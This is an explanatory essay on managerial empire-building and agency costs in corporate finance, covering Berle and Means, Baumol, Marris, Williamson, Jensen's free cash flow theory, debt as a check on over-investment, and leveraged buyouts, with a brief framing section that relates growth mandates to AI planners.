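# Managerial empire-building and what it teaches about AI planners told to grow

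## Owners, managers and growth beyond the owners' interest

Empire-building is the expansion of an organisation beyond the size that serves its owners. In a company this can mean extra staff, larger budgets, new factories or the purchase of other firms. Economists have written about it since the 1930s, mostly in relation to large companies owned by thousands of shareholders and run by a few salaried managers. They worry that managers can benefit from running a bigger company even when its growth harms the shareholders.

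Suppose a manager spends 100 of the company's money on a new plant that will bring in 88 in one year's time and nothing after that. The owners could have earned 10% on their money elsewhere, so the 88 is worth 88/1.10 = 80 today. The investment makes the owners 20 poorer, but the manager now runs a larger firm.

Economists call the owners the principal, the party who delegates a decision, and the manager the agent, the party who makes it. The plant's net present value is the value today of its future cash minus its cost, or 80 − 100 = −20. Funding a project worth less than it costs is over-investment, while passing up a project worth more than it costs is under-investment. Because the plant makes the firm larger than is good for its owners, funding it is also a small case of empire-building. None of these definitions depends on motive. The manager may want a bigger firm or may believe the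 plant is worth 120, but the owners lose 20 either way.

The standard explanation for why a manager would build the plant knowing what it is worth goes back to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) describes it as the most highly cited paper in financial economics. The explanation depends on how much of the company the manager owns. If the manager holds 5% of the shares, they bear only 1 of the 20 lost, and the other shareholders bear 19. The plant then looks attractive to the manager if running a bigger firm is worth more than 1 to them. A manager who owned the whole company would build it only if the extra size were worth more than 20 to them, and nobody else would have grounds to complain.

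The manager in Jensen and Meckling's model is a founder who sells part of the company and then enjoys comforts partly at the new shareholders' expense, such as thicker carpets or "a larger than optimal computer to play with". This founder is not an empire-builder, and if anything the firm ends up too small. Each further share the founder sells to pay for growth weakens the founder's reason to be careful with money, until more growth is no longer worth it. According to Stulz, Jensen later turned from such comforts to whole projects, arguing that managers of large corporations could pick investments that suited them but destroyed shareholders' wealth, especially where the firm had free cash flow (cash left after it has funded every project with positive net present value).

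### What delegation costs

What did carry over from the 1976 paper was its accounting. Agency cost is what the principal loses by delegating, and Jensen and Meckling define it as the sum of three things:

- Monitoring costs, which the principal pays to watch and restrain the agent. Shareholders who pay auditors to go through the company's spending are monitoring. Jensen and Meckling also count budget limits and incentive pay.
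- Bonding costs, which the agent incurs to guarantee good behaviour. A manager might sign a contract that forbids large purchases without the board's consent. This has a price even if the manager is honest, because the same clause will sometimes block or delay a good purchase.
- The residual loss, which is whatever the principal still loses after all that. If the plant gets built anyway, the 20 goes here.

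If the owners spend 3 on audits, the contract costs them 2 in missed opportunities, and the manager still builds the plant, which loses them 20, the agency cost is 25.

If buyers foresee that a founder will indulge at the company's expense after selling shares, the founder bears the whole loss. Suppose a company would be worth 1,000 under a founder who owned all of it, but only 900 once the founder owns half and starts indulging. Buyers who foresee this will pay 450 for the other half, not 500. The founder ends up with 450 in cash and shares worth 450, a loss of 100. Founders therefore have a reason to volunteer audits and restrictive contracts, since any value these preserve comes back to them in the price of the shares.

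Sensible owners therefore don't aim for zero agency cost. They stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than it saves, so some bad projects will still get through. Jensen and Meckling point out that the resulting loss is inefficient only by comparison with a world in which obedience is free, or at least cheaper. The argument also depends heavily on the founder being there to sell the shares, so it offers much less reassurance about an old company whose present managers never sold any. Jensen and Meckling left large companies with scattered shareholders for a future paper, which Stulz notes they never wrote. Jensen took up the problem with Eugene Fama instead.

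### Why owners delegate, and why they can't just spot the bad projects

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) set out to explain why companies run by people who own little of them survive, when letting only owners manage would avoid the expense of delegation.

Companies are often run by managers who don't own them, in large part because the facts that matter for a decision in a complex business sit with many different people and are hard to pass on. It is easier to let those people propose and carry out the decisions. A large company also needs more capital than a few people can comfortably supply, and outside shareholders can each hold a small share of many companies, so that no single failure ruins them. A firm whose managers had to own it would lose this spreading of risk. It would have to choose managers for their wealth and appetite for risk as well as their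 skill, and managers with everything they own in one company tend to turn down good projects that are risky. Shareholders also can't run a large company themselves, because thousands of them can't meet to approve each factory, and most of them would have little to contribute if they did.

Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations of this kind survive because some people propose and carry out projects while others approve them and check the results. In a listed company, the board of directors heads the second group.

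But approval only helps if the people approving can tell an 80 from a 120, and most of what they know about a project comes from the person who wants it. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) provides some of the more direct evidence on this. It reports a 2010 survey of 992 Western European companies with several lines of business, which 115 chief financial officers completed. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 71% agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and 56% agreed that these managers prefer running large divisions to small ones. Many also reported that the financial projections they receive are biased towards winning the division more money. Headquarters try to counter this in various ways, such as demanding a higher rate of return than they need. Even so, on average about 40% of capital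 spending went ahead without headquarters' explicit approval.

Finance chiefs work at headquarters, so this is only headquarters' account of the divisions. It also concerns headquarters and divisions, while this section is mainly about shareholders and chief executives. Still, shareholders are further from daily operations than any finance chief, so they probably don't see more.

An empire-building manager can get bad projects approved without lying. Gregor and Michaeli (2024) model a board that must accept or reject a project based on a report from an empire-building chief executive. The report is credible, but the chief executive decides how it is put together. A simple example, not from their paper, shows how this can hurt the owners. Imagine ten projects that each cost 100, of which six are worth 120 and four are worth 80. The average is 104. If the chief executive truthfully describes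 each project as "more likely than not to pay off", and the board can learn nothing further, the board does best to approve all ten. Because the description is vague, the owners gain only 40 overall, instead of the 120 they would have gained from the six good projects alone.

### Four ways to end up with the same bad plant

A manager could build the plant in the earlier example, which costs 100 and is worth 80, for four different reasons that are easy to confuse.

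The manager may want a bigger firm for the prestige and perks it brings. This manager knows the plant is worth 80 and wants it anyway. The 56% figure from Hoang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, though someone might also prefer a large division because the job pays better.

The second source is that the manager gets rewarded for size. Often the reward is informal and comes as a later pay rise. *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions* (Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that reward size openly, through growth-promoting bonuses that depend on a measure of the firm's size, usually revenue. Its example is the drug company AbbVie, which bought Pharmacyclics in 2015. AbbVie's chief executive had a $1.8 million bonus that depended partly on revenue, and the company narrowly reached the revenue target, but only because it could count Pharmacyclics'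 sales. AbbVie's shares fell by about 4% when it announced the purchase. We can't tell from one case whether the bonus caused the deal, and $1.8 million seems a weak reason to spend $21 billion. But the contract counted acquired revenue towards the target whether or not the purchase benefited shareholders.

A third kind of manager overestimates the project and thinks the plant is worth 120. This manager sees no conflict of interest. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, argue that such managers over-invest when the company has plenty of its own cash and cut back when they would have to raise money from outsiders, because they think outsiders charge too much for it. In data on large American companies, they found that investment rose and fell with cash flow significantly more under overconfident chief executives.

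Finally, the board may have told the manager to grow. If it asks for revenue to double in five years, the manager builds the plant because it adds revenue. This manager might have no taste for size, no bonus and an accurate estimate of 80. The fault lies in the instruction, which specified size when the owners cared about value. Bakke and colleagues treat this as a serious rival to their own explanation, since a board that wants growth for its own sake might both write growth bonuses and welcome acquisitions. In principle, removing the bonus would distinguish the two explanations, because a manager who was after the money would lose interest in the plant, while one who was following orders would still build it.

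Real managers can have several of these reasons at once. The distinction matters because the later evidence bears on different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. The most familiar remedy is to give the manager more shares. At 20% ownership, the manager's own part of the loss on the plant rises from 1 to 4, which should discourage someone who merely likes size and might outweigh a modest bonus. But it won't deter a manager who believes in the plant and will be glad to own more of the company building it. Malmendier and Tate identify overconfident chief executives by their persistent failure to reduce their personal exposure to their own company's risk. Similarly, rewriting a manager's bonus doesn't change a board's order to grow.

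Evidence that owners lost money on an expansion has a similar limit, since it is compatible with all four sources. For acquisitions, researchers usually look for that loss in the announcement return, the change in a firm's share price around the announcement of a deal, beyond what market movements explain. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes estimating what the shares would have returned without the news, typically from their past relation to the market, and subtracting that from their actual return. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing, 2023) describes a popular shortcut, which subtracts the market's own return instead, and a usual window for acquisitions, from two trading days before the announcement to two days after. With the shortcut, if the buyer's shares fall 3% over those five days while the market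 rises 1%, the announcement return is −4%.

### When the agent is an AI system

The fourth source doesn't obviously require a human agent, even if the other three do. An AI planner is an AI system that breaks a broad goal into steps and assigns them to tools, people or other AI systems. A growth mandate is an instruction to increase the size of something, such as revenue or users, with no stated stopping point. "Increase the number of people who use our app each month" is a growth mandate, but "Get the app to 50,000 monthly users, then stop" is not.

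## 1932 to 1970: theories of managers who pursue size

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners, and that their managers usually owned very little of them. Later work on agency costs grew out of this observation.

Bratton (2020) notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* that Means produced the book's statistics. Means had published some of them a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), which covered the 200 largest American railways, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Together, these companies held nearly half of the country's corporate wealth outside finance. Means tried to work out who controlled each one, meaning who had the power to choose its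 board of directors.

The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder held 0.34% of its shares. The 20 largest together held 2.7%, and none of them was a director. A shareholder in such a company could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, a form giving their vote to a committee. But the managers picked the committee, so in effect they picked the directors whose job was to oversee them.

By Means's count, managers controlled 44% of the 200 companies and 58% of their combined wealth. In another 21% of the companies, someone with a small stake kept control through a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or shares without votes. Groups that owned half or more of the shares controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth.

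These figures are less certain than they look. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the rest he relied on newspaper reports and "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of the percentages were based on "careful guesses". He also counted a company as management-controlled if its dominant shareholder was another company run by its own managers. Shareholders could still remove managers, though it could be difficult. John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, forced out its chairman in 1929, but he needed an expensive public campaign to do it. Historians have since challenged the whole account. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed the dispute in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and concluded that ownership patterns varied, but the separation of ownership and control was still a sensible reference point for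 American companies.

Even a perfect count would show only that managers could neglect the owners' interests, not whether they did or what they would do instead. Berle and Means raised this question, but economists didn't build formal models of what managers might want until around 1960.

### Baumol: revenue above a profit floor

William Baumol set out one of the earliest such models in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959). Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces it partly to an exchange of letters with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith had argued that large firms with few competitors don't charge the most profitable price, because they dislike changing prices. Baumol objected that this might explain why prices stay put but not why they are at a particular level. He suggested that managers were after sales instead. Galbraith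 replied that Baumol's draft contradicted itself, since managers seemed to care about sales when setting prices and about profits when investing. Four days later Baumol offered the compromise that became his model, in which managers maximise sales as long as profit doesn't fall below some minimum.

By sales Baumol meant revenue, not the number of units sold. Suppose a company can charge a price of 100 minus its output, and each unit costs 20 to make. Four possible outputs look like this:

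| Output | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 55 | 45 | 2,475 | 1,375 |

If output is Q, profit is (100 − Q)Q − 20Q, which equals 1,600 − (Q − 40)². Profit therefore peaks at 1,600 when output is 40, and any other output lowers it by the square of the distance from 40. If the owners insist on a profit of at least 1,575, the manager can produce anywhere from 35 to 45 units and will choose 45, because it brings in the most revenue. With a floor of 1,500, the manager can produce up to 50. Revenue also peaks at 50, so lowering the floor further would not change output. Owners who stopped checking altogether would lose 100, or about 6% of the profit they could have had.

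The manager stops at 50 units only because the target is revenue. A manager who wanted to sell as many units as possible would increase output until profit fell to the minimum the owners allowed. With a profit floor of 1,200 they would make 60 units, and with a floor of zero they would make 80 and sell them all at cost.

The model also predicts how companies react to change. If the company's rent goes up by 16, a profit-maximiser still makes 40 units, since the rent is the same whatever the output. Baumol's manager, who was making 45 units with a profit floor of 1,575, now falls 16 short. To get back to the floor, they cut output to 43 and raise the price from 55 to 57. Baumol thought that large firms pass on higher overheads to their customers in this way because they have a reserve of unclaimed profit.

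If the floor is low, the model can also predict that a manager won't react to a change that would make a profit-maximiser react. Suppose the floor is 1,300 and unit cost rises from 20 to 22. The profit-maximiser cuts output from 40 to 39, but Baumol's manager stays at 50 because the profit there, 1,400, is still above the floor. Fritz Machlup discussed this kind of case in his 1966 presidential address to the American Economic Association. In the published version, *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967), he accepted that the model explained several instances in which firms hadn't responded to higher costs, but noted that other simple models could explain them too.

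Baumol's evidence that managers care so much about sales was mostly informal. He said that when he asked managers how business was, they told him about sales. He also argued that falling sales put off customers, retailers and lenders, and that managers' pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on a company's size than on its profit. The worry about customers and lenders doesn't help his case much, because a company that cared only about long-run profit would share it. The argument from pay is better, because managers can gain from growth while the owners lose.

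### Marris: growth under the threat of takeover

In 1962 Baumol replaced revenue with the growth rate of revenue as the thing managers maximise. This makes profit more than a minimum that managers have to meet, because a company needs profit to pay for growth, or at least to persuade others to pay for it.

Robin Marris, a British economist, developed a similar theory in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964). In his theory, managers want their company's capital to grow as fast as possible. But if they invest more than is good for shareholders, the share price falls, and eventually it becomes worthwhile for an outsider to take over the company and dismiss them.

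An example, with numbers that aren't from Marris, shows how much freedom this leaves. A company has capital of 100 and can follow one of three plans for ever. Faster growth means taking on worse projects, which lowers earnings. The owners could earn 10% elsewhere.

| Growth per year | Earnings next year | Reinvested | Paid to owners | Value of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13 | 4 | 9 | 150 |
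| 6% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| 7% | 8 | 7 | 1 | 33 |

The last column uses a standard formula. A payment of 9 next year that then grows by 4% a year is worth 9/(0.10 − 0.04) = 150 today.

The owners would prefer 4% growth, while a manager who wanted growth and had no fear of a takeover would choose 7%. Suppose a takeover costs the buyer 60 more than the current value of the shares, in fees and in the premium that shareholders demand for selling. If the manager chooses 7%, the shares are worth 33, so a buyer can spend 93, switch the company to 4% growth and own something worth 150. If the manager chooses 6%, the shares are worth 100, so a buyer would have to spend 160 to get the same 150, and nobody bids. The manager therefore settles for 6%, which leaves the owners 50 worse off than they would be at 4%. The accounts wouldn't show this loss, because the company still earns the 10% that its owners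 could get elsewhere.

Marris's theory predicts that companies will grow faster and pay out less than their shareholders want, and that the gap will be wider where takeovers are more expensive. Economists tested this decades later, when the law made some American companies harder to take over. The theory also implies that bidders will target companies with a low stock market value relative to their assets, as in the 7% row, and researchers were still testing that in the 1980s.

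Galbraith brought these ideas to a much larger audience in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He argued that the specialists and managers who run a big company pursue growth in sales once profit is high enough to keep outsiders from interfering. In a 1973 letter that Chirat quotes, he wrote that they do this partly because growth brings higher salaries and easier promotions to the company's bureaucracy.

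### Williamson: a taste for staff

In Oliver Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964), managers value profit, but they also value having more staff and spending money on comforts for themselves. They don't necessarily want higher sales. Williamson (1972) calls this liking for particular kinds of spending "expense preference". The constraint is again a minimum profit. Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion* that shareholders and the financial market expect enough profit to pay dividends, and managers who fail to provide it risk their jobs.

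The model predicts that head-office staff will grow in good years, when profit is far above the minimum, and shrink quickly in bad ones. It also implies that a manager who weighs staff against the owners' profit may well hire more people when the tax on profits goes up. If the tax is 30%, an unnecessary assistant with a salary of 100 costs the owners 70, because the company would have paid the other 30 in tax. At 50%, the assistant costs them only 50. A profit-maximiser wouldn't hire the assistant at either rate, because the tax reduces what the assistant earns for the company and what they cost by the same proportion.

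Williamson supported the model with field studies of companies that had cut back in downturns. He observed that in some companies with volatile demand, white-collar employment varied more over the business cycle than blue-collar employment. This is surprising, because a factory with fewer orders needs fewer people on the production line but presumably still needs someone to do the accounts. If a company can shed much of its office staff and carry on, perhaps it never needed them all. In the 1980s, in *Microanalytic Business History*, he claimed only that some of the data seemed to support the model.

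A handful of companies can't establish how common this is, and heavy cuts don't prove waste. A company short of cash might dismiss researchers whose work would have become profitable in five years. The company itself may not know whether it has cut waste or valuable work. Caves and Krepps (1993), in *Fat*, found no accepted way in the personnel management literature to translate white-collar output into revenue, partly because so much of the work happens in teams. Without such a method, surplus staff can accumulate more easily and are harder for anyone studying the company to identify.

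Caves and Krepps also looked for the surplus more broadly. They calculated that in the median American manufacturing industry of the 1970s, executive, administrative and managerial employment grew about 21 percentage points more than output. Because new ways of organising work might explain this, they looked at what happened to office jobs across manufacturing industries between 1967 and 1986 when companies came under pressure. By the 1980s, surges in imports and changes in corporate control were both significantly reducing these jobs. Share prices had also begun to rise when companies announced cuts that included white-collar layoffs and reorganisation. Williamson's model predicts these results, which are on a much larger scale than his own cases. But Caves and Krepps concede that they can't rule out every reason an efficient company would make the same cuts, such as losing business to imports.

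### Would a profit-maximiser look any different?

Machlup had a more general doubt about these models. He agreed that managers want many things besides profit, and listed a dozen, but questioned whether this makes much difference to what economists usually try to predict.

His example was a tariff that shuts out foreign competitors. Prices and profits rise, and managers may respond by taking longer coffee breaks and playing more golf. But nobody would seriously expect them to relax so much that output falls. Output rises a little less than it would have under more energetic managers, and economists couldn't have said how much it would rise anyway. Where competition is strong, he argued, managers' other aims can change the size of a response but not its direction. A company under such pressure also can't give up profit for long.

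Machlup accepted that managers in industries with only a few firms have room to pursue goals other than profit, and he thought the models of Baumol and Williamson were simple enough to be useful there. But he couldn't recall researchers ever showing that a firm's pattern of behaviour was inconsistent with maximising profit.

The earlier example shows why that is hard to do. An outsider sees a company making 45 units and selling them at 55. If each unit costs 20, the manager is sacrificing profit for revenue. But if each unit costs 10, then 45 is exactly the output that maximises profit. Unless the outsider knows the cost of an extra unit, which company accounts rarely show, the two companies look the same. Watching them react to a change in demand may not help either, because both increase output if customers become willing to pay 20 more per unit at every level of output.

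The rise in rent would distinguish the two kinds of manager, because only the revenue-maximiser reacts to it. A change in the tax on profits would also distinguish them, and Machlup said that he would want managerial motives in a model of the short-run effects of corporate tax. His objection is therefore narrower than a claim that the two are indistinguishable, although economists in 1967 had rarely observed the ways in which they differ.

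He also disputed the importance of scattered shareholders, Berle and Means's central fact. In his view, managers have freedom mainly because they have no urgent worries about earnings, and scattered shareholders may not even be necessary. He has a point about competition, but he probably goes too far. An owner who runs a company sheltered from competition can also spend its profits on assistants, but nobody else pays for them, just as nobody else pays when a sole owner builds a bad plant.

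### The conglomerates of the 1960s

Early corporate charters specified what business a company could engage in, so a rifle maker that wanted to sell pots and pans would have needed its shareholders' approval. By the 1960s large American companies faced few such limits, and many bought unrelated businesses. These companies became known as conglomerates. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), for example, bought the car-rental company Avis in 1965 and the Sheraton hotel chain in 1968.

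The new theories seemed to fit conglomerate mergers. Owning hotels doesn't make a telephone company's phones cheaper to produce, but it does make the company bigger. Dennis Mueller made the connection explicit in *A Theory of Conglomerate Mergers* (1969), arguing that managers who want growth will accept a lower return on an acquisition than their shareholders would, and so are attracted to deals that a profit-maximising buyer would turn down.

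But there were other reasons to buy unrelated businesses. Congress had tightened antitrust law in 1950, which made it harder to buy a competitor or a supplier, so even a company with good reasons to expand might have had to do so in an unrelated industry. Such deals could also raise a company's share price. Suppose a conglomerate earns 100, has 100 shares, and investors value it at 20 times its earnings, or 20 a share. It buys a company that also earns 100 but that investors value at only 10 times earnings, and pays with 50 new shares. The combined company earns 200 on 150 shares, so earnings per share have risen by a third, though neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for real growth and keep valuing the company at 20 times earnings, the share price rises by a third too. The managers then have a reason to do another deal even if they don't particularly want a bigger company.

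Alfred Chandler's history *Strategy and Structure* (1962) led Williamson to doubt that managers had as much freedom as his own model assumed. It described how large American companies had reorganised themselves into separate divisions under a head office. The head office no longer ran daily operations, so it could compare the divisions and move money to wherever it would earn most. Williamson likened such a company to a miniature capital market. If he was right, a well-run conglomerate might put its money to better use than its businesses would separately. This structure is a good way to restrain division managers who want bigger divisions, provided that the head office knows enough to judge them. Finance chiefs' answers in Hoang and colleagues' survey give some reason to doubt that it does. The structure is a much weaker answer to Baumol and Marris, because the manager who wants the whole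 company to be bigger works in the head office.

Economists of the 1960s had no good way to tell which account was right for a given company. To show that ITT was too large, they would have needed to know what it could have earned at a smaller size. The profit floor in Baumol's model and the cost of a takeover in Marris's were both hard to observe, so economists could make either model fit almost any growth rate by assuming a suitable value. They also could not easily estimate what shareholders had lost in a particular acquisition, because researchers began to measure share-price reactions to company news only at the end of the decade and applied the method to mergers later still.

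## From 1986: free cash flow, debt and buyouts

The theories of the 1960s explained how managers could put size ahead of profit, but gave little guidance on which companies would do it most. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) expected the worst over-investment in companies that earn a lot of cash and have few good ways to reinvest it.

Suppose a company takes in 100 a year after expenses, and its projects with positive net present value cost 60 in total. The remaining 40 is free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Shareholders could earn a normal return on it elsewhere, so the company should pay it out to them. If the manager instead puts it into projects worth half their cost, shareholders lose 20 a year, and the company can continue this for a long time without danger of failing.

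### Why managers keep the cash

Paying out 40 leaves the manager in charge of 40 less. It also makes the company more likely to need money later from investors, who will look at what it is for and may refuse or charge a lot. A manager who pays for projects out of retained cash avoids all of this.

Jensen also cites Kevin Murphy's finding that executives' pay rises more when sales grow faster. He points to George Baker's observation that companies tend to reward middle managers with promotions more than with yearly bonuses. Growth creates more vacancies for them to fill, so this practice can push a company to expand even if the chief executive doesn't particularly want it to be larger.

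Competition would normally limit the waste, but the companies with the most money to waste often face the least pressure from customers and rivals. Their free cash flow tends to come from activities that earn far more than the same resources could earn elsewhere, such as broadcasting under a scarce licence, and competition is weak in those activities.

### What debt adds to a promise

A manager who wants to reassure shareholders can easily pay out this year's 40, but it is harder to make a believable promise to pay out next year's. The manager can announce a "permanent" dividend increase and later reverse it. Share prices drop sharply when companies cut their dividends, which gives the manager a reason to keep the promise, but shareholders have no legal right to a dividend that the board hasn't declared.

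Lenders do have a legal right to be paid. Jensen's remedy was for the company to borrow heavily and use the money to buy back shares, or to give shareholders bonds in exchange for some of their shares. If the company then owes 40 a year and doesn't pay, its creditors can take it to bankruptcy court. In the terms of the 1976 paper, the manager has bonded the promise. This works only if the company pays out what it borrows. If it borrows 400 and keeps the money, its manager has another 400 to invest.

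Debt payments remove cash, so a manager who had 100 to invest now has 60. This limits the manager every year, even if nobody thinks bankruptcy is likely. Debt also threatens the company with bankruptcy, which matters most when the payment is close to what the company earns. If it earns 100 and must pay 95, a rise of 6 in its costs puts it in default. That risk gives the manager a strong reason to control costs, and employees may accept a plant closure they would normally fight. Jensen thought companies that needed to shrink often wouldn't do so without a crisis of this kind.

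Removing cash and threatening bankruptcy also have different side effects. Removing cash can leave a company unable to pay for a good project, and the threat of bankruptcy can turn into an actual bankruptcy after a bad year that was nobody's fault. If shareholders had another way to enforce a payout, they could remove the cash without the threat of bankruptcy.

Jensen excluded fast-growing companies whose profitable projects need more money than the companies earn. Such a company has no free cash flow, and it has to go to investors for money regularly anyway. He thought debt was more useful in companies with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and most useful in companies that had to shrink.

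His first evidence came from share prices. More than a dozen earlier studies had measured two-day price changes when companies announced changes in their financing. Prices rose by an average of 21.9% when companies issued debt in exchange for ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9% when they did the reverse. Prices fell slightly when companies sold new debt for cash, which fits the theory because the sale gives managers more money to spend.

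Interest is tax-deductible, so some of the gains may reflect lower taxes. Jensen replied that share prices also rose when companies issued preferred shares in exchange for their ordinary shares, which brings no such tax saving. He didn't rule out the possibility that managers who commit to large payments are revealing that they expect the company to do well, which would raise the share price even if they had never wasted anything.

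Jung, Kim and Stulz later tested whether the reaction depends on the company's prospects, as Jensen's argument implies, in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*. They found that companies without good investment opportunities had larger price reactions when they issued shares than companies with them, which suggests that investors care what the manager could do with the money.

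### The oil industry

Jensen's main case was American oil. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the industry expanded because it expected them to keep rising. Then consumption and forecasts of future prices fell, leaving oil companies with too many refineries and too much oil in reserve. They were also extremely profitable, because the oil they already had was now worth much more. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey.

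High profits on old wells don't show that a new well is worth drilling. Jensen cites B. Picchi, an analyst at Salomon Brothers, who estimated that 30 large oil companies earned less than 10% before tax on what they spent on exploration and development between 1982 and 1984. By these estimates, a dollar of that spending bought future cash worth at most about 90 cents, and in some cases less than 60 cents.

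Oil companies also bought businesses in other industries. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought Reliance Electric and an office-equipment maker, and Sohio bought the mining company Kennecott. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he partly blamed bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry.

The managers may simply have been wrong about the price of oil, since estimates of poor returns depend on prices that nobody knew when the drilling started. But John McConnell and Chris Muscarella had found that between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced increases in exploration and development, and to rise when they announced cuts. In other industries, share prices rose when companies announced more investment. Investors therefore doubted the oil companies' plans at the time. That makes over-investment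 more likely, but it doesn't show whether the managers wanted bigger companies or sincerely believed in their wells.

Jensen also reported on three companies that gave the money back to shareholders. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. They bought back 25% to 53% of their shares and cut capital spending heavily, and their shareholders gained 20% to 35% of the companies' market value, $6.6 billion in total. Diamond Shamrock bought back only 6% of its shares, cut its cash dividend by 43% and increased spending on exploration by $100 million a year. Its market value fell 2% on the day of the announcement.

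Four companies are a small sample, and a takeover threat can raise a share price by itself. But takeovers were unusually common across the oil and gas industry. Jensen reported in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* that it made up 13.5% of the value of American companies at the end of 1984 but 26.3% of takeover activity by value in 1981–84.

In 1986 the oil price fell by about half, which gave economists a useful experiment. Owen Lamont, in *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), studied the non-oil businesses that oil companies owned. These businesses cut their investment compared with others in the same industries, although cheaper oil hadn't obviously harmed their own prospects. Oil money had evidently been paying for some of their investment. It is harder to tell whether they cut wasteful projects or good ones, and nearly all the later evidence has the same problem.

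### How large should the payment be?

Jensen acknowledged that too much debt is costly but didn't model the cost. René Stulz did, in *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990). The manager in his model wants to invest as much as possible, and shareholders can see neither the company's cash flow nor its projects. The manager always says the company needs more money, so shareholders don't believe it even when it is true. If a debt payment takes too much cash out of the company, the manager can't persuade shareholders to put it back.

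A simplified example shows the resulting trade-off. A company has 100 in cash, can't raise more, and must fix its debt payment before it knows how many good projects it will have. Good projects are worth 1.5 times their cost, and poor ones are worth half their cost. The good projects cost 60 in total in the bad state and 90 in the good state. The manager funds the best projects first and then spends the rest on poor ones.

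Without debt, in the bad state the company gains 30 on its good projects and loses 20 on its poor ones, so the owners have a net gain of 10. In the good state it gains 45 and loses 5, for a net gain of 40. The table compares these results with those under two possible debt payments.

| Debt payment | Owners' gain in the bad state | Owners' gain in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 15 | 45 |
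| 40 | 30 | 30 |

A payment of 40 saves 20 in the bad state, because the manager has nothing left for poor projects. In the good state, it prevents 30 of spending on good projects, which would have gained 15, and 10 of spending on poor ones, which would have lost 5, so the net cost is 10. If the probability of the bad state is p, the payment is better than no debt when 20p > 10(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

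The firm could also take on a smaller debt. A payment of 10 gains 5 in both states, since it removes only money that the manager would waste anyway. Raising the payment to 40 gains another 15 in the bad state but loses 15 in the good one, so it is worth doing only if the bad state is more likely than not. If the bad state has a probability of 40%, a payment of 40 is better than no debt, but a payment of 10 is better than either.

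The assumption that the manager funds the best projects first matters a great deal. It is reasonable if the manager enjoys running successful businesses as well as large ones. But if the manager instead spends the first 40 on poor projects that are personal favourites, a debt payment of 40 in the bad state takes money from good projects and leaves the favourites untouched. The payment then turns the owners' gain of 10 into a loss of 10.

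The debt payment also works better when the company's needs are easier to predict. Stulz notes that managing risk can increase the benefit of debt. If a company protects itself against swings in its cash flow, its owners can more often set a payment that fits its needs.

Removing cash doesn't help if the manager can borrow it back. Hart and Moore showed in *Debt and Seniority* (1994) that long-term debt can prevent this borrowing if it is senior, meaning that the company must repay it before any later loan. They study a manager who wants to build so badly that no affordable bonus would stop him, in a company that must borrow to build.

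For example, suppose the existing business will bring in 100 and the manager wants to spend 50 on a project that will return only 40. If the company has no debt, lenders will provide the 50, because the existing business can repay them. If the company already owes 100 of senior debt, new lenders can count only on the 40 and will refuse. They would still fund a project that returned 60. The debt therefore stops the bad project and allows the good one, whether or not the lenders care about the shareholders' welfare.

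This works perfectly only because everyone knew that the existing business would bring in 100. If it turns out to be worth 120, the manager has 20 to spare and can fund the bad project. If it turns out to be worth 80, lenders will refuse to fund the good project, because the first 20 of its return would go to the old creditors. So the owners again have to weigh over-investment against under-investment. Hart and Moore conclude that a company should have more long-term debt if its existing business is more valuable, and less if its new projects are likely to be good. This is a more exact version of Jensen's exception for growing companies.

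The old creditors could agree to give up part of what they are owed so that a good project can go ahead, but such agreements are hard to reach. A large company may have thousands of creditors, and each would rather the others took the loss. Hart and Moore cite a study of listed American companies in severe difficulty between 1978 and 1987, which found that attempts to renegotiate outside bankruptcy failed more than half the time. If renegotiation were easy, the best policy would be to load the company with debt and make the manager ask permission for everything.

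A more basic problem with debt as a remedy is that managers usually choose how much the company borrows. Hart and Moore avoid this by assuming that the choice is made by a founder about to sell the company, or by a manager who needs to fend off a hostile bid. In Morellec's model, the manager chooses by weighing a taste for empire against the risk of losing control of the company, and prefers low debt. Morellec argues that this can explain why real companies borrow as little as they do. If so, the companies that would benefit most from debt may be the least likely to take it on.

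### Buyouts

In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors, often including the existing managers, buys a whole company or division, mostly with borrowed money. Jensen reported that debt of ten times the owners' investment was not uncommon, and that the top managers often received 15% to 20% of the shares. The investors who arranged the deal held most of the rest and controlled the board. Favoured targets had stable businesses, plenty of cash and little prospect of growth, which is where the gains should be under his theory.

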